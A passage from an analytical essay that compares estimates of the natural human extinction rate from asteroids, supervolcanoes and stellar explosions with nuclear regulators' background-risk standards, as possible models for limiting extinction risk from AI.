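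FitCoal uses a tally of how many genetic variants are rare in a sample and how many are common. Very different population histories can produce almost the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history that had only a mild decline but produced nearly the same tally as the severe bottleneck. FitCoal inferred a sharp collapse that was not in this history, while two other methods recovered roughly the right history. They also found it odd that the original study detected the collapse only in African populations. Africans and non-Africans split less than 100,000 years ago, so they should share any event from 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

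The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues), which compared FitCoal with mushi, a method their critics had used, against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and recovered a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. The team also reported no significant difference between the African and non-African bottlenecks, which answers one of the objections. But recovering a simulated bottleneck doesn't by itself answer the test by Deng and colleagues, because a method that detects real bottlenecks can also detect false ones.

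In another reconstruction, a bottleneck came earlier and affected only part of the ancestral population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The population that contributed about 80% of modern ancestry shrank sharply just after the split, but the other population's survival did not depend on it.

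None of these results changes the bound, because the formula uses only the fact that humans survived, not how narrowly. A real near-extinction would be more useful for guessing how far the true rate lies below the bound. If our ancestors had even odds of surviving one natural crisis in two million years, the extinction rate would be about 1 in 4 million per year. That rate is hard to apply to the present, because 1,280 breeding individuals are far easier to wipe out than 8.2 billion people. Other human populations may also have been doing well at the time. Popular Archaeology's *genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors* quotes a commentary by Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer, who think humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa and that any effects on other populations were limited or short-lived.

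### A bound used as a ceiling

The popular range for the natural rate, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per year, closely matches the range of these upper bounds, 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 870,000. Ord also estimates the total natural risk at 1 in a million, which gives that figure some independent support. The cross-checks don't support 1 in 10,000, and even the highest background rate for other species, 1 in 500,000, is fifty times lower.

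Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wanted to find out whether human-made risks are greater than natural ones. Overstating the natural rate is safe for that purpose, because a lower true rate would only make human-made risks greater by comparison. They take John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper bound on the natural rate.

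Overstating the natural rate is no longer safe when the same number serves as a ceiling on risk from AI. A regulator who wants near certainty that the natural rate is below the bound has to choose 1 in 14,000, which allows AI to add about 570,000 expected deaths a year. If modest confidence is enough, the regulator can choose 1 in 870,000, which allows about 9,400. The stricter standard of evidence therefore permits about 60 times as much risk from AI. If the true natural rate is 1 in 30 million, a ceiling of 1 in 14,000 allows about 2,000 times as much risk as nature imposes, and a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 allows about 35 times as much.

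Such a ceiling would also move whenever palaeontologists revised the human record. Accepting the Moroccan fossils as the start of the species lowers the strictest bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 23,000. The risk that developers were permitted to impose would fall by more than a third, even though neither the natural hazards nor the AI systems had changed.

A survival bound is still useful for showing that a technology is more dangerous than nature. Russell's view of current AI implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, roughly 14 times the loosest bound. That risk estimate rests on his judgement, because AI has no comparable survival record from which to calculate a bound.

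## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions counted separately

Human survival sets an upper bound on the natural extinction rate, but the true rate could be far below it. To estimate the rate itself, researchers take each natural hazard in turn and multiply how often it happens by the chance that it would kill everyone. They then add up the results:

natural rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

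Here f is the number of events per year and p is the lethality, the chance that one event causes extinction. A kind of impact that happens once every 50 million years and has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone adds 1 in 500 million to the yearly risk of extinction.

Scientists can work out how often these events happen from craters, telescope surveys and volcanic deposits. They have no comparable evidence for how likely each is to kill all humans, because no event ever has. Estimates of that likelihood rely on climate models, the fates of other species and a lot of judgement. For very large eruptions, these estimates differ by a factor of millions, which is why published natural extinction rates are so far apart.

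### Asteroids and comets

Impacts are the natural hazard whose frequency scientists know best. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) models the near-Earth asteroids, correcting telescope counts for the objects telescopes miss, and estimates that one wider than 1 km hits the Earth about every 640,000 years. Craters on the Moon provide a check, because the same population of asteroids hits both bodies. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) quotes a lunar rate of 1.3 impacts per 10 million years for objects of this size. The Earth is a target about 13.4 times larger, so the craters imply one such impact here about every 570,000 years.

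Estimates for larger asteroids have changed more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a 1994 estimate of one impact every 6 million years for objects over 5 km. *NEOMOD 3* gives about 30 per billion years, or one every 33 million years, which is less than a fifth of the earlier rate.

*The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025) lists only three near-Earth asteroids over 10 km: Eros, Ganymed and Eric. *NEOMOD 3* gives a large near-Earth asteroid about a 1.5 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth each year. At that rate, three of them would produce one impact every 220 million years. The most recent known impact of this size was 66 million years ago. The 220-million-year figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three because it is based on three objects.

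That impact, off the coast of Mexico, burned everything within 1,000 km. The worst damage came from dust, ash and sulphate particles that blocked sunlight and cooled the planet. According to *summary of the precipice*, a summary of Ord's book, every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms died out. Humans weigh much more than that, but unlike dinosaurs they can store food, build shelters and plan.

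Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that safe places would remain after a 10 km asteroid hit Earth, and puts the threshold for extinction at about 100 km. An asteroid that size would release enough energy to boil the top 200 metres of the oceans and surround the planet with hot rock vapour. Extrapolating from the known asteroids, he estimates that one such impact occurs every 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

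| Diameter of object | Average interval between impacts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| over 1 km | 640,000 years | *NEOMOD 3* |
| over 5 km | 33 million years | *NEOMOD 3* |
| over 10 km | roughly 200 million years | three known asteroids |
| over 100 km | 30 billion years | Salotti's extrapolation |

Raising the threshold for an extinction-level asteroid from 10 km to 100 km in diameter lowers the estimated extinction rate by a factor of more than 100. Salotti chose a size at which no part of the Earth's surface would be survivable. This standard is very demanding, because a 30 km asteroid might leave some places habitable and still kill everyone through years of failed harvests.

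### What the sky surveys have found

The long-run frequency of impacts overstates the risk this century, because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids and can calculate where they are going. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids over 1 km. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or 20% of the total, according to the magazine *Astronomy* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with an estimated 50 left to find.

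These counts are less exact than they look. *NEOMOD 3* puts the whole population over 1 km at 830, give or take 60, but NASA has already found more than 830. This is probably because astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

If none of the 874 known asteroids will hit the Earth this century, the remaining risk comes from the 50 unknown ones, about 5% of the population. Taking 5% of one impact per 640,000 years gives about 1 in 12 million per year, or 1 in 120,000 over a century. Ord gives the same figure in *The Precipice* for an impact over 1 km in the next hundred years. A natural ceiling based on the long-run average impact rate could therefore be about 18 times higher than one based on the current risk. Whether a limit on AI risk should fall as telescopes improve is a separate question.

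The search for smaller objects is much less complete. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Such an asteroid could destroy a city. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that one hits the Earth about every 11,000 years, although this comes from a simulation in which only three of five million objects struck. *NEOMOD 3* estimates the interval at about 20,000 years.

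The European Space Agency's *Newsletter May 2026* (2026) reports 41,608 known near-Earth asteroids, and the total is rising quickly. Most new discoveries hardly affect the extinction risk, because the objects are far too small to cause human extinction.

Engineers have also shown that they can move an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, and changed Dimorphos's course. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026. Its first close images show a crater the size of a sports stadium across the asteroid's entire width (Lea, 2026, *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*). ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) describes one whole side of Dimorphos as a flattened crater.

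This is impressive for an object about 150 metres wide, but a 10 km asteroid has roughly 300,000 times the volume. No deflection system is ready for use, even against the smaller ones. Salotti thinks an attempt to deflect a 100 km asteroid would probably fail, but he expects centuries of warning, which he thinks people could use to settle on Mars.

Comets from the outer solar system are a different problem because they arrive with little notice. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 comets over 100 km wide are on orbits that cross the Earth's. Each returns about every 165,000 years and has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth on each visit. Together, these figures give an impact probability of 2.2 × 10^−14 per year, or 1 in 45 trillion. He expects at most six years of warning and considers extinction highly probable after such an impact. He warns that his figures could be wrong by a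 factor of 10 to 100.

### Supervolcanoes

The frequency of supereruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, is much less certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) estimated one eruption every 1.1 million years, while Jonathan Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated one every 17,000 years, about 65 times as often.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that the higher frequency exceeds their most conservative bound on the extinction rate, 6.9 × 10^−5 per year. This is a slip, because one eruption every 17,000 years is 5.9 × 10^−5 per year, just under the bound. The higher frequency does exceed their less conservative bounds, so they still need to argue that most supereruptions would not kill everyone.

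The survival record supports that argument. If supereruptions happen every 17,000 years, the genus *Homo* has lived through about 118 of them in two million years. If each had a 10% chance of killing all humans, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 250,000. At 2% each, it would be about 9%. So if supereruptions are this frequent, their average chance of killing all humans is probably no more than about 2%.

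If supervolcanic eruptions happen only every 1.1 million years, our ancestors faced about two of them, and surviving two is weak evidence that such eruptions are unlikely to cause extinction. Even if each had a 50% chance of causing extinction, our ancestors would have had a 28% chance of surviving. But eruptions that rare add little to the yearly extinction risk, even if each one is very dangerous. Although the disputed frequency estimates differ by a factor of 65, multiplying each by the highest lethality that the survival record allows gives a similar limit, roughly 1 in a million per year.

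The best test case is Toba, in Indonesia, which 74,000 years ago produced the most severe eruption of the past two million years. Glowing rock fell up to 100 km away, and ash a metre thick covered places as distant as India. Some researchers have argued that the human population collapsed at about the same time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect several findings that weigh against this:

- Climate records averaged over decades show no severe volcanic winter in Africa.
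- Archaeological finds show communities in South Africa thriving both before and after the eruption.
- Most great apes show no population collapse around that date, with the possible exception of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

The evidence does not rule out a short disaster and a quick recovery, since a few terrible years can disappear in an average over decades. The evidence from great apes is harder to reconcile with such a disaster, because they had no stored food or clothing and would have suffered from a sudden winter at least as much as people did. Orangutans are less puzzling because they lived on the same island as Toba. The Toba eruption probably did not bring humanity close to extinction, and volcanologists generally doubt that any single eruption could.

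Climate models give different estimates of how much a supereruption would cool the planet. The cooling comes from sulphur dioxide, which forms droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. A very large eruption produces larger droplets, which reflect less light for their mass and fall out of the air sooner. McGraw and colleagues found in 2024 that the assumed droplet size accounts for much of the difference between earlier estimates. They concluded that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however much sulphur dioxide an eruption releases, although it could reach 5°C under their most pessimistic assumptions.

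Flood basalt eruptions are larger and slower than supervolcanic eruptions, with lava pouring out over hundreds of thousands of years. They happen roughly every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists link several of them to mass extinctions. People would have far longer to adapt than after an asteroid impact, but they would have to cope with a damaged climate for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Nobody has a good basis for estimating the chance that they would fail.

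### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

A supernova, the explosion of a dying star, would probably have to happen within a few tens of light years of Earth to do serious damage here. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of intense radiation from certain collapsing or merging stars. It could do similar damage from several thousand light years away, but only if the beam pointed at Earth.

In both cases the radiation would break up molecules in the upper atmosphere and start reactions that destroy ozone. More of the Sun's ultraviolet light would then reach the surface, harming crops and the plankton at the base of ocean food chains. People could protect themselves by staying indoors or covering up, so the main threat to the species would be hunger.

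Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one dangerous supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst every 170 million years, or about one event of either kind every 63 million years. The astrophysicists Adrian Melott and Brian Thomas estimated in 2011 that harmful stellar explosions happen once every 250 to 500 million years. The two estimates differ by a factor of four to eight, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how lethal such explosions would be. Some researchers suspect that a gamma-ray burst started the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 445 million years ago, but no stellar explosion has been confirmed as the cause of a mass extinction.

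As with asteroids, the current risk from stellar explosions is lower than the long-run average, because astronomers know of no star within a few tens of light years that is about to explode. Ord puts the risk at 1 in a billion per century, or 10^−11 per year. This is about 1,600 times lower than the combined frequency in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' list.

### How lethality divides the estimates

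Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes is 1 in 10,000 per century, or 10^−6 per year. Vasco Grilo's *supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arrives at 3.4 × 10^−14 per year, about 30 million times lower. He multiplies three numbers:

1. The yearly chance of an eruption worse than Toba is about 1 in 74,000, because the last one on that scale happened 74,000 years ago.
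2. The chance that such an eruption would cool the planet by at least 5°C is 1 in 400. Grilo assumes that McGraw and colleagues would have to be wrong about droplet size in two separate ways, and he gives each error a 5% chance.
3. The chance that this cooling would kill everyone is 1 in a million.

The last number accounts for six of the powers of ten and has the weakest support. Grilo starts from a mammal species' typical lifespan of a million years, which implies about a 1 in a million chance of extinction in an ordinary year. He then applies that chance to a year in which the world has suddenly become as cold as the last ice age, which would surely be more dangerous.

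Grilo uses models of nuclear winter to argue that people could still eat after 5°C of cooling. He calculates that farms could supply about 2,180 calories per person per day, which is above his threshold for adequate food. But this assumes that countries share food fairly, people eat the crops now grown for livestock, and households waste nothing. If those conditions failed, billions might starve. Even then, humanity would go extinct only if every isolated group with food stores or a fishing fleet also died. Grilo is probably right that the lethality is very low, but his evidence doesn't show that it is as low as 1 in a million.

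The estimate also depends heavily on the reasoning being right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo has misunderstood how eruptions harm people, and that in this case an eruption worse than Toba has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. That possibility alone adds about 1.4 × 10^−11 to the annual extinction risk, 400 times his whole estimate. Defending a figure near 10^−14 therefore requires extraordinary confidence in every step.

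A volcanologist who replied to Grilo agreed that the risk of extinction from eruptions alone is extremely low, but objected to a single number that relied so heavily on one new paper. He pointed out that the last supereruption, in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, happened before farming societies appeared, and that today's food trade depends on a few growing regions and shipping routes. He thinks eruptions matter mainly because they could leave humanity less able to survive a war or another disaster. Grilo replied that economic growth has made famine less deadly, and that a catastrophe requiring several misfortunes at once is less likely than any one of them.

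Different definitions explain a little of the gap between Ord's and Grilo's estimates. Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, while Grilo counts only extinction in the near future. But if half of Ord's figure for supervolcanoes were direct extinction, that half would still be about 15 million times Grilo's figure.

The estimates for asteroids divide in the same way. Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is 10^−8 per year. In the debate over particle colliders around 2000, physicists used figures between 10^−8 and 10^−9. Assuming that the impact of a 10 km object kills everyone gives similar figures, 1.5 × 10^−8 per year if one hits every 66 million years and 4.5 × 10^−9 if one hits every 220 million years. Grilo instead takes Salotti's estimate for giant comets, 2.2 × 10^−14, as the whole risk from asteroids and comets.

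The 100 km threshold explains only part of this drop. Salotti's long-run rate for asteroids over 100 km is 3.3 × 10^−11 per year, 1,500 times his figure for comets. He leaves it out of his estimate for the coming century because no asteroid that large is near the Earth now and people would have ample time to prepare. Grilo's number is therefore an estimate of the present danger, while the physicists' figures are closer to a long-run average. Both can be called the natural rate from impacts, although they differ by five or six orders of magnitude.

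### One sum under two sets of assumptions

The size of the disagreement is clearest when the risks from all the hazards are added together. Suppose a cautious regulator assumes that an asteroid over 5 km, a flood basalt eruption and a stellar explosion would each have an even chance of killing everyone, and that a supereruption would have a 1 in 100 chance, which is consistent with the survival record. A second regulator uses Salotti's figure for comets and Grilo's for supervolcanoes, and gives the remaining hazards Grilo's lethality of 1 in a million.

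| Hazard | Average interval | Yearly rate, high lethality | Yearly rate, low lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 33 million years (over 5 km) | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 2.2 × 10^−14 |
| Supereruptions | 17,000 years | 5.9 × 10^−7 | 3.4 × 10^−14 |
| Flood basalts | 32 million years | 1.6 × 10^−8 | 3.1 × 10^−14 |
| Supernovae | 100 million years | 5.0 × 10^−9 | 1.0 × 10^−14 |
| Gamma-ray bursts | 170 million years | 2.9 × 10^−9 | 0.6 × 10^−14 |
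| Total | | 6.3 × 10^−7 | 1.0 × 10^−13 |

The first total is about 1 in 1.6 million per year and the second about 1 in 10 trillion, so the ceilings differ by a factor of about six million. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the first regulator would let AI add about 5,100 expected deaths a year, and the second would allow about one every 1,200 years.

Changing the disputed frequency of supereruptions has a much smaller effect. If they happen every 1.1 million years and the other high-lethality assumptions stay the same, the first total falls by a factor of 13, to 4.8 × 10^−8. Better dating of volcanic deposits could settle this part of the disagreement, but geological evidence can't establish whether eight billion people could feed themselves through a volcanic winter.

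Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is about 60 times stricter than the first total and about 100,000 times more lenient than the second.

The lower total is also sensitive to what it leaves out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list vacuum collapse as a hazard. This hypothetical change in the state of empty space would certainly destroy the Earth. Physicists have shown only that it happens less than once per billion years on average. The true rate may well be zero, but entering the upper bound of 10^−9 in the second column would raise its total by a factor of about 10,000, while changing the first total by less than 1%.

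The sum also leaves out natural diseases and any hazards that nobody has identified. Researchers consider it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would kill everyone, but that is a much weaker claim than a probability of 1 in 10 trillion per year. The sum doesn't include disasters that happen together either. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago happened while a flood basalt was erupting in India, and scientists still debate how much each contributed to the extinctions. A modern impact could also start a war if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack, and it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths a regulator should count as natural.

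## Background risk as a standard for radiation and nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have judged man-made risks against background risks since the early 1950s. Like the natural ceiling, their rules start from a danger people already live with. But regulators have often allowed the industry to add only a fraction of that danger, and the background risks they use are mostly not natural.

### Natural radiation as a yardstick

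Everyone receives radiation from space, rocks and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. In the United States these natural sources give the average person roughly 300 millirem a year. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, the unit of dose that American regulators use.) The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a licensed facility give a member of the public at most 100 millirem a year, about a third of the natural dose.

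A proposed rule that NRC (2026) announced in July 2026 uses natural radiation to put such doses in proportion. The Commission assumes that each rem adds a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. Over 70 years of exposure, that gives the following risks:

| Dose | Millirem per year | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Current constraint on airborne releases | 10 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Proposed constraint | 25 | 1 in 1,100 |
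| Limit for a member of the public | 100 | 1 in 290 |
| Natural background | about 300 | about 1 in 100 |

Actual doses are usually much lower than the limits. The Environmental Protection Agency studied airborne releases from 412 facilities and found that most gave people no more than 1 millirem a year and none gave more than 10.

Natural radiation is itself harmful, so the public limit is not simply equal to the natural dose. According to Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, scientists once assumed that radiation caused cancer only at doses high enough to damage tissue visibly, but animal experiments in the 1940s cast doubt on this. By the early 1950s, the international body that recommends radiation limits had stopped calling its limits risk-free and was describing the risk as "small compared to the other hazards of life".

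The Commission still uses the linear no-threshold model, in which the chance of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Under this model, an extra 300 millirem from a power plant does as much harm as the 300 millirem from nature. A limit equal to background radiation would let licensees double the cancer risk from radiation and would allow about 10,000 extra deaths among a million people exposed for a lifetime. The natural ceiling has the same problem, since it allows AI to double the risk of extinction.

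The natural dose also varies a lot from place to place, mainly because of radon. Someone who moves to a house with more radon may receive a larger extra dose than a nuclear plant could legally give them. This suggests that people don't worry much about doses of this size, though they might not accept the same dose from a company.

Workers in the nuclear industry have a much higher limit, 5,000 millirem a year, or about 17 times the natural dose. The Commission chose it in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from cancer caused by the job would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation. In this case the Commission did allow a risk as high as a background risk, but it used the risk of other jobs as the background.

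### Reducing doses below the limit

Licensees have also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce doses that are already within the legal limit, under a principle called ALARA ("as low as is reasonably achievable"). The July 2026 proposal would remove this principle. Licensees could ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year, and for higher doses they could compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. The Commission suggests valuing each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person) at $5,200. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million for each death prevented.

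The proposal responds to a 2025 executive order. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order told the Commission to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC rejected a system in which any dose below a fixed limit counts as harmless, because scientists have not established a safe threshold for cancer. They can't easily test for one, because about 20% of Americans die of cancer and a lifetime of exposure at the public limit would add only about 0.35 percentage points, which is very hard to detect.

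Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist quoted in UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), objects that dropping ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. Similarly, if a ceiling on AI risk came with no duty to go lower, a developer just below it would have no reason to adopt even a cheap precaution.

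### Reactors and meteorites

Accidents are harder to regulate than routine doses because serious ones are rare. Until the 1970s, engineers assumed unfavourable conditions and added safety margins, but they had no method for calculating how likely a disaster was. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the Commission in October 1975, introduced such a method. It traced the sequences of failures that could release radiation and estimated the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

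The study's executive summary compared the risk of reactor accidents with other risks. It gave the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people as about 1 in a million per year with 100 reactors running, and gave the same figure for a meteorite strike that killed as many.

The comparison drew heavy criticism. It counted deaths soon after an accident but not later deaths from cancer, which could be far more numerous. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty and that the summary described the full report poorly. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

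Whipple points out that the study relied heavily on judgement about how often particular parts would fail. Such an analysis also leaves out any accident sequence that nobody has thought of, and nobody can estimate how much those omissions matter. But he credits the study with finding that small leaks, interruptions to the water supply and human error were major sources of risk, at a time when federal research was concentrating on large leaks. All three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. The study identified the most important failures more reliably than it estimated the total risk, and only the total can be compared with the risk from meteorites.

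Even if both figures had been correct, they would have shown only that 100 reactors added about as much risk of a mass-casualty disaster as meteorites did. The study gave no reason to accept that much risk.

### How the Commission arrived at 0.1%

After the Three Mile Island accident, official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it expected reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes several competing proposals, which differed mainly in what they compared reactors with.

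Chauncey Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, came closest to a natural standard. He wanted designers to aim for about one-hundredth of the minimal risk everyone faces from natural hazards. The NRC history gives his target both as 1 in 100 million per person per year and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher. The stricter figure is the same as the one Russell later proposed for extinction. Starr also set an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, based on the ordinary risks of daily life.

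The Commission's advisory committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output from nuclear power, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If this is an exponent on the number of early deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. With the same formula, even this mild risk aversion would make each death count almost 100 times if all 8.2 billion people died, though the committee didn't have extinction in mind.

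The Commission proposed its 0.1% figure in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986. They include two numerical objectives:

- An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents of no more than 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

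Both backgrounds include man-made risks, so neither is a natural rate. The first covers accidents Americans are generally exposed to, such as car crashes, falls, fires and drownings. Natural disasters cause only a small share of accidental deaths. The second includes cancers caused by smoking and workplace chemicals as well as those caused by ageing and natural radiation.

In the 1980s about 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The objectives therefore come to roughly 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer. Under the same rule, a society with more dangerous roads could tolerate more dangerous reactors, because its accident rate would be higher. The natural extinction rate at least doesn't rise when people take more risks.

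The Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but said that a plant could exceed it without necessarily adding a significant risk. A person who received the full dose limit of 100 millirem every year would face an annual cancer risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times the cancer objective. The objective is stricter partly because it is an average over everyone within 10 miles, while the dose limit protects the most exposed individual.

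### What the goals do in practice

An NRC policy paper notes that the goals are not a regulation, although they have influenced the agency's decisions. The Commission uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and a plant can't get a licence merely by meeting them. In 1987 the advisory committee said such caution was necessary because of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

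The Commission therefore also relies on several layers of protection. In the 1983 trial version of its statement, it set an objective that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor, far looser than either of the meltdown rates Russell has quoted. It dropped that objective from the final statement but proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should be less likely than 1 in a million per year. A core can melt without causing a disaster if the containment building around the reactor holds. Nobody has yet shown that AI developers could rely on a comparable barrier once a system had escaped their control.

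The numerical objectives have not changed since 1986. In NRC's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998), agency staff saw a need for changes, and a draft "Revision 1", titled NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, dates from about January 2001. But NRC's *Commission Policy Statements*, a list last updated on 27 August 2026, includes the 1986 statement and no later revision. The July 2026 proposal on radiation deals with doses and does not replace the goals.

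### A thousandth of the natural extinction rate

A rule modelled on the safety goals would be a thousand times stricter than the natural ceiling. If the natural extinction rate is 1 in a million per year, 0.1% of it is

0.001 × 10^−6 = 10^−9

or 1 in a billion per year. The total extinction rate would rise from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million. Humanity's expected survival time would fall by about 1,000 years out of a million, compared with 500,000 years under the natural ceiling.

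A regulator could also copy the first safety goal literally and limit each person's risk of death from AI to 0.1% of the risk from ordinary accidents. Because extinction would kill everyone, this limit would allow an extinction risk of up to 1 in 2 million per year. The table compares the two versions with the natural ceiling and Russell's limit.

| Rule | Extinction risk allowed per year | Expected deaths per year |
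|---|---|---|
| Natural ceiling, at 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 0.1% of the risk from ordinary accidents | 1 in 2 million | 4,100 |
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 0.1% of a natural rate of 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The two versions of the 0.1% rule differ by a factor of 500, so the choice of background matters almost as much as the percentage. The version based on ordinary accidents is so lenient because the Commission wrote its objective to limit the risk to each individual. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and each faces a risk of 1 in 2 million per year, one death is expected every 2,000 years. An extinction risk of 1 in 2 million per year would apply to all 8.2 billion people.

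Geography also limits how far reactor risks add up. Few people live within a mile of two plants, so a limit on the risk from each plant works fairly well as a limit on each person's total risk from reactors. An AI system capable of causing extinction would threaten everyone, wherever its developer was based, so a regulator would have to divide a single allowance of 0.1% among all developers.

A limit set at 0.1% of the natural extinction rate still depends on the estimate of that rate, so the limits would differ by the same factor as the estimates. The Commission had an easier task because it could calculate its background risks from records of hundreds of thousands of deaths a year.

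A small percentage does protect against a moderate error. If a regulator mistook the survival bound of 1 in 870,000 for the natural rate, and the true rate was 1 in 30 million, a 0.1% rule would still limit the added risk from AI to about 3% of the true natural risk.

### Natural standards and their problems

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide written for the Commission, discusses the practice of taking limits from nature as the method of "natural standards". The method uses the level of a hazard that humans have lived with through their evolution to help decide how much of it an industry may add. Such a standard doesn't depend on what a particular government or industry has grown used to, and setting it doesn't require putting a price on a life.

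One objection is that industrial exposure adds to natural exposure. Background risk would make more sense as a standard if the new source replaced the old one, but nuclear plants don't remove radon from people's homes.

The method also fails for things that don't exist in nature. The natural level of a newly invented chemical is zero, so a strict natural standard would ban it even if it were harmless. AI doesn't exist in nature either, but the natural ceiling avoids this problem because it compares outcomes rather than exposures, setting the risk of extinction from AI against the risk from asteroids or volcanoes.

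That change removes the best biological argument for natural standards. Human cells can repair some of the damage that radiation does to DNA, so it is at least plausible that people can cope with doses similar to those their ancestors received. A species can't adapt to extinction. Humans have survived a low rate of extinction-level disasters because none has killed them all, which gives them no tolerance for a higher rate.

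Natural standards also leave out benefits. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people choose among courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver may accept more danger to pass a slow car than to make a trip that can easily wait. Fischhoff therefore rejects a single acceptable level of risk for all technologies and proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.

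He also thinks it matters who gets the benefits. A fixed limit treats everyone living beside a factory alike. A middle-aged worker may have chosen to live there for the cheap housing and short commute, while a child next door may face the same risk only because the family couldn't afford to move when the factory opened.

The natural ceiling has the same fault, since it would allow the same extinction risk from an AI system that cured cancer as from one that wrote advertisements. The Commission partly avoided this problem with a separate goal, which compares the risk to society from nuclear power with the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, so that the benefit is roughly equal on both sides. A similar test for AI would compare a powerful general system with safer, more specialised tools for the same work, and would reject the general system if the tools were good enough.

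## Particle colliders and the asteroid test

Around 2000, physicists discussed using the risk from asteroids as a limit on the risk of extinction from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was about to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The feared accident was the destruction of the Earth, so the dispute is a much closer precedent for a ceiling on extinction risk from AI than reactor regulation, where the worry was harm to a plant's neighbours.

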